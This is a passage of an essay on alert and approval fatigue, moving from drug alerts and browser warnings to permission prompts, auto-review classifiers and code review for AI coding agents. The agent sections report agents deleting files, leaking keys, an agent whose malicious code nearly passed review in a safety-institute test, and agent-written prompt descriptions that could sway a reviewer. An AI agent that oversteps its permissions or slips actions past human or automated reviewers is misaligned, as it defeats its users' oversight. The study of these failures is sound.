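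A 30% drop is large enough that adding reminders can reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose she accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per visit, or 0.6 per visit. With four, she accepts 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49. In this example the total starts to fall with the fourth reminder, and the median clinician in the study was already getting 3.2 per visit.

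But the comparison is between clinicians, and nobody assigned reminders at random. Those who got more may have got worse ones, or had patients whose problems left less time for vaccines. (The statistical model adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, which helps somewhat.)

Repeated alerts are easier to interpret. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode it 88% of the time when it appeared again, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. They may have just been consistent, since they had already decided what to do for that patient and little had changed. Either way, repeats rarely affected what clinicians did, and they made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts.

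Ancker and colleagues tested separately for habituation over time by following six newly introduced reminders month by month. They expected acceptance to start high and then fall. This happened for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and more likely because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season than because clinicians had habituated. This is rather weak evidence against habituation, since there were only six reminders and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

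### Making serious alerts look serious

If doctors have trouble telling important alerts from unimportant ones, the software could help by sorting alerts by severity. A tiered system blocks the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupts the doctor for moderately dangerous ones, and shows the mildest in a note that she can ignore without clicking anything.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals whose software checked for the same interactions, though only one displayed the alerts in tiers. Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, which they could not override, while doctors at the other hospital accepted 34%. The middle tier is a better comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. They accepted 29% with tiers and 10% without.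 The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston made the opposite change, replacing its own tiered outpatient software with a commercial system in which every interaction alert interrupted the doctor and none blocked the order. Interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 drug orders, and acceptance of middle-tier alerts fell from 29% to 7.5%. Doctors also became less likely to accept alerts about the same pairs of drugs, so the extra trivial alerts in the new database can't fully explain the drop.

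The hospital then switched off the mildest tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of middle-tier alerts rose from 6.9% to 9.2%, recovering only a small part of the earlier drop. The tiers may have mattered more than the number of alerts, or doctors who have learned to distrust a system may be slow to trust it again. The new system also showed its alerts later and let doctors dismiss several at once, and the hospital made all these changes on the same day.

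*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports a similar result from another medical center. The share of orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of alerts that doctors accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Doctors may have read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before, because removing alerts that people rarely accept raises the acceptance rate even if attention doesn't change. If each of those orders produced one alert, the number of alerts doctors accepted fell from about 1.4 to 1.2 per 100 orders.

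### The alert that was too hard to override

The blunt alternative is to make alerts hard to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010, using alerts about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

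The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a control group, in which a pharmacist intervened as usual, or to a "nearly hard stop" group. In the hard-stop group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group succeeded, compared with 13.5% of the 148 in the control group.

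The university's review board at first refused to approve the study because it considered the alert so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. About six months into the trial, the board stopped it because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

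At the control group's rate, 194 alerts would have produced about 26 successes. The hard stop produced 111, or about 85 more, but it delayed treatment for four patients, one for every 21 additional orders changed. By the reasoning in the previous section, it was worth having only if a delay did less than 21 times as much harm as letting a doctor prescribe the pair. That ratio is based on only four patients, though, and most patients who take both drugs would presumably not have bled. The measure of success would also count a doctor who gave up on a drug her patient needed, a flaw that matters for any blocking interface.

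Hard stops usually change what people do. TechTarget describes a review in which three of four direct comparisons favoured them over alerts that people could easily dismiss. They seem best suited to drug combinations that are almost never justified. Even this pair didn't quite qualify, because some 300 patients a year at Penn still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with certain HIV patients.

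### Browser warnings and warnings that change

Web browsers interrupt people in much the same way when a site is suspected of fraud or can't prove its identity. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox to see how often people continued past them. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate, which is supposed to prove its identity, and 70% of Chrome's.

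So people don't click through every warning, and two browsers' warnings about the same kind of problem can get very different responses. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It also remembered by default when a user had accepted a site's certificate, so users saw fewer repeat warnings. Akhawe and Felt couldn't say how much each difference contributed, and the two browsers' users may also differ. As with drug alerts, continuing isn't always wrong, because a certificate warning often results from careless setup of a legitimate site.

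In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues studied habituation by showing people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and kept falling after that. It dropped much less when the warning looked different each time.

This may explain why the monthly figures from the New York clinics showed so little decline. If most of the drop happens within the first few times an alert appears, it could be over before the first month ends.

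In a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, and it again fell more slowly when the warning's appearance changed. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones paid less and less heed to warnings about what the apps could access, but those who saw changing warnings still heeded them more at the end than those who saw the standard ones. The benefit lasted at least three weeks, which is short compared with the years a doctor or developer spends with the same software. Changing the appearance also draws attention to every warning, including the useless ones.

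### Fewer clicks or fewer injuries?

Most of these studies measure what people click. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at what happened to patients. Ray and Wilson (2026) examined 22 earlier reviews and found just one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. The rest relied mainly on counts of alerts, overrides and acceptances.

Studies that measure harm have found little clear benefit from drug interaction alerts. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. The odds of the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent fell by 14%, but that estimate is uncertain, with a range from a 44% fall to a 34% rise. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts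 on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 69 studies of many kinds of alert, reports more favorable results. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. In one exception, wound infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

If many alerts do little good, removing them should be fairly safe, and recent studies support this but don't prove it. In the 2025 study *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the doctors surveyed said they dismissed alerts without reading them. The researchers removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing didn't change significantly. This suggests the alerts had no effect on prescribing, but it doesn't show whether removing them affected injuries. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*,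 from 2026, describes filters that ignored brief or minor abnormalities and cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 5. The study doesn't show whether the remaining alerts covered the patients who were really getting worse.

Machine learning can filter alerts more selectively. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes systems that learn which alerts to suppress from each prescriber's past responses, though so far the evidence shows only that they can work in single hospitals. A system that learns from overrides will learn to hide whatever doctors ignore, including alerts they were wrong to ignore, and the override rate will fall whether or not the hidden alerts were important. The patient's history may be a better guide. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance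 assertions* looks for evidence in the record that the patient has already tolerated the drug, which is a reason to drop an alert whether or not the doctor usually reads it.

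## Permission prompts and code review for AI agents

The clinicians in the New York study received roughly 20 reminders and drug alerts per working day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer who approves a coding agent's actions one at a time may face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

### What the prompt shows

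Suppose Claude Code is about to run a project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt in manual mode is titled "Bash command" and shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. "Yes" allows the command once. The next option also saves a rule that lets Claude Code run any command starting with `npm test` in that project without asking again, even in later sessions. Some prompts offer to switch to auto mode, in which an AI classifier, instead of the developer, judges whether actions are too risky to run. The last option is "No".

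A permission prompt is management by consent, so the agent's command waits until the developer answers. But refusing can take more effort than approving. If she chooses "No", the agent usually stops working unless she also opens a comment field and types a reason. That extra work probably makes her less willing to refuse.

The description in a permission prompt is the easiest part for a reviewer to read, but it comes from the agent whose action she is supposed to check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier, unlike the human reviewer, never sees such descriptions, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision.

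### Commands that look harmless

Even a developer who ignores the description and studies the command may not be able to tell what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from wiped drives to leaked passwords. Some described actual harm and others a weakness that could lead to it. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative for a sound decision. (Six reports fall into both groups.)

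One uninformative prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe how `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, could run a malicious script hidden in an outside package the program uses. The script could copy the key the developer uses to log in to other computers, and nothing in the prompt would look unusual.

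Long commands can also make approval prompts hard to review. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a dense script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A developer who chose that option would also be approving later edits to other files.

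A single character can make a command dangerous. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to notice the missing quotation marks in a command that otherwise matched the agent's intention.

A safe `cargo build` and a dangerous one look equally suspicious, so in signal detection terms d′ is zero for that pair, and greater caution only produces more false alarms. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command, on one line. More informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, tend to accompany file edits rather than commands.

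Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their experimental filesystem lets the agent run commands but holds back its changes to files until the user has reviewed them. It asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a login key, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user would have to catch it in the final review, which she might also approve without reading.

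The 290 reports can't show how often prompts fail, because a developer who reads a prompt and refuses it has nothing to report.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Estimating a hit rate requires showing people a command known to be dangerous and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by an outside company for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

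Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From the published figures one can work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone.

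Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many similar ones. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show that command, and people who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

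Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. If all of them had done as well as the early group, the share who caught it would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%, so shorter sessions would help a little.

We can't tell whether the reviewers failed to recognise the danger or needed overwhelming evidence before they would stop the agent, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, a hit rate of 13.6% implies a d′ of about 0.8, so they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused one in a thousand, d′ would be about 2, the same as for the example reviewer in the first section, and their main problem would be a very high threshold. Better information on the screen would help more in the first case, and an easier way to refuse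 would help more in the second.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers had no code of their own to lose, which is a good reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to developers in general. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers may likewise have approved deletions more readily because their environment was disposable.

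However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful. Developers working on their own projects also admit to approving requests without reading them carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing every request defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

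Many developers try to save their attention for risky requests, and 77% said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if developers can recognise such requests. A command such as `python3 setup.py` can run a script that deletes files, even though nothing in the command mentions deletion.

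Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions came from people's own projects, which addresses part of the objection. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so it would mislead if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than the other.

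Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, and it promotes the mode as letting agents work longer without interruption. The commands Anthropic considered "clearly dangerous" may well resemble the examples it used to design its classifier. Real cases can be less clear-cut. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic wrote that auto mode couldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

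These objections make the size of the gap uncertain, but they seem unlikely to reverse it for people who click through prompts in the ordinary way. The experiment is much weaker evidence about an engineer who reads every line before changing a live database. She might catch most of what the testers missed, but nobody has measured how often she would.

### When people expect danger

People catch a far larger share of dangerous requests when such requests are common. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that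 were meant to be clearly dangerous.

Some players did well only because they blocked nearly everything. About 35% of all players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt, even though they knew that threats were coming.

In a more controlled experiment, Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The 34 people who decided on each action one at a time blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the actions the task required.

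Some of the "misses" may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away.

Both results fit the prevalence effect, but the people, tasks and prompts also differed from those in Anthropic's study, so the results don't prove that prevalence caused the difference. Yan's plain-language descriptions may have helped as much as the number of bad actions did. Still, the results suggest that people can recognise many bad requests when they expect to see them, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain the low figure in Anthropic's study.

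### What a 97% approval rate means

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate alone is no better evidence than the override rates for drug alerts, because most requests are harmless.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how often the actions that trigger approval prompts are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval, and the automatic reviewer denied seven of those, or about 1%.

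Suppose 1% of Claude Code's prompts also deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99% of them, so users who approve 97% are refusing more than they need to. Out of 1,000 prompts they refuse 30, and those 30 could include all ten dangerous ones or none of them. If users are no better than Anthropic's testers, they catch one or two of the ten, and the other 28 or so refusals fall on actions that were safe or that the user just wanted done differently. (The 1% is itself uncertain, since an automatic reviewer also makes mistakes and OpenAI's engineers may not be typical users.)

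Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives a developer far more to disagree with, and she might reject one because she has changed her mind about the feature. The difference therefore doesn't show that she would catch a larger share of dangerous steps if they appeared in a plan.

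### Rules that approve actions in advance

Many developers deal with frequent permission prompts by turning some of them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of a general-purpose language tool, such as `python` or `node`. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules, so the two groups together could make up 48% of all users or about 24%.

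The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start any other program. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of Codex users who allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had given standing permission for a command that starts another copy of the agent with its safeguards switched off.

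Others skip some or all prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. For these users, the hit rate on permission prompts matters less, because many commands run without one.

Narrow rules can help, because a developer who stops seeing requests to run her own tests gives up little oversight and may pay more attention to the remaining prompts. Hospitals switch off trivial alerts in the hope that doctors will respond the same way. Broad rules remove dangerous requests along with harmless ones. They can also cover more than the user realises, because Anthropic's software compares them with the text of a command rather than its effect. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `devbox run`, which runs programs in a prepared environment, also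 matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, even though `rm` deletes files. Rules that forbid commands can cover too little, because the agent may write the same command in a form the rule doesn't match.

Yan also tested whether rules would work better if they referred to consequences. A second group of 35 people each set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, when they made them badly. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for people who had set no rules and approved everything individually. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

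Yan can't say why people who had set rules were more lenient. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already filtered out anything serious. Yan also assigned some members of this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. The safest conclusion is that offering people rules doesn't ensure they will commit to any. Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

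### Reviewing the agent's code

Developers also check an agent's work after it has finished, usually by reviewing a pull request (a set of proposed code changes). The reviewer can read the changed lines and take as long as she likes. In one such review in July 2026, a maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, but several of the agent's attempts came close to succeeding, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

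People may still become less careful as they review more of an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months. When each person's reviews were put in order and divided into ten stages, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The rest were comments that neither approved the code nor asked for changes. Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of people's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

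Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, down from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79, and 28% fewer words. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were reliable would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely.

A drop in review comments is weaker evidence of declining effort than it seems, because the number of comments also depends on how many faults the reviewer finds. If an agent's code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will find less to criticise, so she will approve more and write less. Yu and colleagues found that the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which could result from either less effort or better code.

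In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' pull requests and 38% of those by human programmers in the same projects. By June, the approval rate for agents was about ten percentage points higher than the rate for humans. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything, but the change could also reflect better code from the agents, since all four of the main agents in the study received updates during the year.

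Yu and colleagues tried to rule out improvement in two other ways. They found that the typical size of a pull request hardly changed, but a pull request of any size can be good or bad. They also found that approvals tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. This is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents, but the effects of experience and date are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. Experience can also bring real skill, since a maintainer may learn which jobs an agent does well and stop giving it the others.

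The median time from submission to review more than tripled, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so it doesn't mean that people read more slowly. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between longer delays and approval, although a growing backlog could well have put pressure on reviewers to approve.

The study didn't measure code quality, so it shows that reviewers' behavior changed but not that they missed more errors. Some habituation seems likely, since people quickly stop paying attention to repeated warnings, but the data are also consistent with a good deal of justified trust. Counting the bugs later found in approved code would help separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-inspecting code from long runs of approvals. Re-inspection would be useful under either explanation because it would show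 whether the approved code was good, but rotation could replace a reviewer who has learned an agent's weaknesses with one who hasn't.

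## Long quiet watches, reminders and planted test errors

Someone supervising drones that mostly run themselves may get no requests for half an hour, while a developer working with a coding agent may get one every few seconds. The drone supervisor still has to be ready to step in when needed. Designers can try to keep supervisors alert by reminding them to look, or by planting errors for them to find.

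### Four hours with four drones

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied how people behave when supervising a system that requires little input. For four hours, each participant supervised a simulated boat, a small plane and two helicopters, one of them armed. The vehicles planned their own routes, but the participant had to identify new targets, approve missile launches, answer occasional chat messages and review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

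Hart (2010) describes the experiment in more detail in a master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. The 30 participants sat three to a room with snacks, internet access and anything they had brought with them, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. Video recordings showed that they were distracted, meaning not looking at the interface at all, for 44% of the time. For another 22% they watched it while doing something else, such as eating. They gave it their full attention for the remaining 34%, and that share fell over the first three hours before levelling off.

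Even so, Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts generally decreased over the four hours. Practice may explain this, and a blinking button is easier to notice than a problem with no alert. So quick responses to prompts are poor evidence that someone is watching between prompts.

The required work took up only about 2% of people's time, but all three groups were busy for about 11% of the session, mostly with searches and new plans that nobody had asked for. People who did more of this found and destroyed targets faster, although their vehicles followed targets less well because the changes kept interrupting the automatic planner. In MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, Cummings suggests that occasional busywork or distraction may keep operators engaged. The experiment only weakly supports assigning busywork, because requesting input three times as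 often didn't change how busy people were overall, and those who took on extra work may just have been more motivated.

The winner gave the screen her full attention 75% of the time. The man who came second scored almost as well, although he spent much of two hours arguing about politics with his back to the screen, turning round to check on his vehicles about once every 86 seconds. The eight best performers were distracted for 41% of the time on average, only slightly less than everyone else. People who paid more attention tended to score better, but the link was weak and fell just short of statistical significance.

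Hart concludes that distraction does little harm if people switch back often enough. That is plausible, but she arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores, and it is based largely on one man. A delay of a minute or so also made little difference to scores, which depended on how quickly people found and destroyed targets over four hours. But the same man could miss an entire 30-second veto window, like the one in the earlier four-drone experiment, between two glances.

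Regular video game players were slower to destroy hostile targets, or destroyed fewer of them. The difference was about half a point on a two-point scale, and Hart suggests that games had conditioned them to need constant stimulation. The result is weak evidence for choosing operators by their hobbies. Each person had at most two hostile targets to destroy, gaming experience didn't predict how well people found targets, and two of the eight best performers were gamers. The statistical procedure also kept the best-fitting of several possible predictors, which makes chance findings more likely.

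### Timed reminders

If a glance every minute or two is enough, perhaps the interface could prompt people to take one. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried this with nine students in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each student completed two four-hour sessions on different days, one with chimes and one without. The chimes sounded like a doorbell and played through wireless headphones, and the number of chimes rose and fell in a regular cycle.

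The chimes did not significantly affect performance, and if anything scores were lower with them. But these students hardly needed reminding, since they were distracted only 12% of the time. Some found the chimes confusing because they were already working when they heard the reminder to pay attention.

The most distracted student looked away for 31% of his session with the chimes, and he was the only one whose attention significantly followed their cycle. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues think the chimes may have helped him. His own score was higher without the chimes, but that was his second session, so practice could have hidden a benefit. One person's results can't settle whether the chimes helped.

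A study of nine people can reliably detect only a large effect. It has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the average improvement is about as big as the standard deviation of the individual changes, which would mean that about 85% of people improved. Testing each person separately also raises the risk of a false positive. Even if the chimes did nothing, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a significant positive correlation between chimes and attention in at least one person. The results justify a larger trial with people who bore easily, but they give designers little reason to add chimes yet.

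### How airports plant threats

Reminders prompt a reviewer to look for errors, but usually there are none to find. A planted test error gives her one, and because the software already has the right answer, it can also record whether she found it. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

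Airports now use it widely under the name threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport. The airport built a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, with each item shown from four angles. During screening, the software inserted one of these images at a random position in the X-rays of 2.9% of passengers' bags. The usual range is 1% to 4%.

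When a screener suspected a prohibited item, she pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the item was fake. If it was, the image of the item disappeared and she had to examine the bag again, because a planted gun could have distracted her from a real knife beside it. If the item wasn't fake, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. The system can also alert a screener when she misses a fake.

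Some airports use a version that shows a prerecorded image of a whole bag with the threat already inside. Staff can check in advance that every image looks realistic. They can also show prerecorded images of bags without threats, which lets them measure false alarms. This version works only where screeners can't see the luggage, as with checked bags, because otherwise they would notice that the image didn't match.

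Permission prompts could work in much the same way. Anthropic's fake dangerous commands, described in the previous section, were in effect planted test errors. In everyday use, the developer would still have to see the real request that the fake replaced and decide on it separately.

### Do the fakes help people find real threats?

The signal detection model from the first section gives a reason to expect that they do. Take the reviewer with a d′ of 2 who minds misses and false alarms equally. With 10 faults among 1,000 actions, her best threshold was 3.3, and she caught only one fault in ten. Now add 30 planted faults, which is about the airport's rate. If she can't tell them from real ones and minds missing them just as much, there are now 990 sound actions to 40 faults, and the best threshold is

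t = 1 + ln(990/40)/2 ≈ 2.6

At that threshold she catches about 27% of the faults, real or planted. She also stops between four and five of every two thousand sound actions, instead of about one. In the model, the planted faults raise her hit rate only by making her more willing to stop actions, so they also cause some extra false alarms.

The most direct evidence comes from naval sonar, where operators listen and watch for faint signals that rarely come. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) reports four experiments in which people received artificial signals and feedback on their performance, and a fifth with trained operators. Detection became markedly faster, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on. False alarms rose modestly, but the operators quickly recognised most of them as mistakes.

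The reporting threshold fell, as the model predicts, but discrimination also improved, perhaps because people spent more time looking at the display. Mackie and colleagues also found that the greater number of signals couldn't explain the whole benefit, so the feedback probably contributed. Psychologists don't know exactly how feedback helps. Diaz and Hancock's *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* distinguishes the information it provides from its effect on motivation. This matters for design because a running score might be enough to motivate a reviewer, but a reviewer who lacks information needs to see which errors she missed and why they were errors.

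At airports, there is stronger evidence that planted threats measure screeners' skill than that they improve it. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in her hit rate on projected threats. A screener one standard deviation below average would catch about 72% of the real items, compared with about 85% for a screener one standard deviation above average.

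This is useful for deciding who needs training. But the study had no comparison group working without planted threats, so it can't show whether the fakes made anyone better at finding real ones. The average hit rate on the fakes rose over the four years, to around 90% or more. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of its library a year.

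### Recognising the fakes

A reviewer who learns to recognize planted errors as fakes can score well without getting better at catching real ones. Airport screeners sometimes say they caught a projected threat image because it looked artificial. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle beside a laptop and belt that line up with the tray.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters. They showed 83 professional screeners images from an airport's own system, some with such flaws and some without. Items at odd angles were easier to find, perhaps because screeners notice them before working out what they are, but items that seemed to pass through others were not. About one image in six had an item at an odd angle, and without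 those flaws the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

The choice of bags had a much larger effect. The software often projected threats onto nearly empty trays, whereas a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered suitcase. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. A planted error can therefore look genuine and still be too easy to catch. Similarly, planting a command to erase the whole disk may be a poor test of whether a developer would notice a malicious installation script.

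Telling people when an item is not a test also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no fake in it. The message "this is not a test" would then have the opposite of its intended effect. They recommend keeping covert tests with real objects, partly because such tests remind screeners that a threat can be real.

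None of these studies measured whether planted errors damage reviewers' trust in the system or in their employer, but they could plausibly do so. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for fakes and to resent unfair ones. A developer who carefully investigates a suspicious command and then learns that it was invented has lost time on her own project. If this happens often, she may treat the next real danger as another exercise. The airport's procedure limits the damage by requiring the same first response to real and fictional threats. Its screeners also knew that it was testing them, but not which bags it would use.

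### What 14 out of 20 tells you

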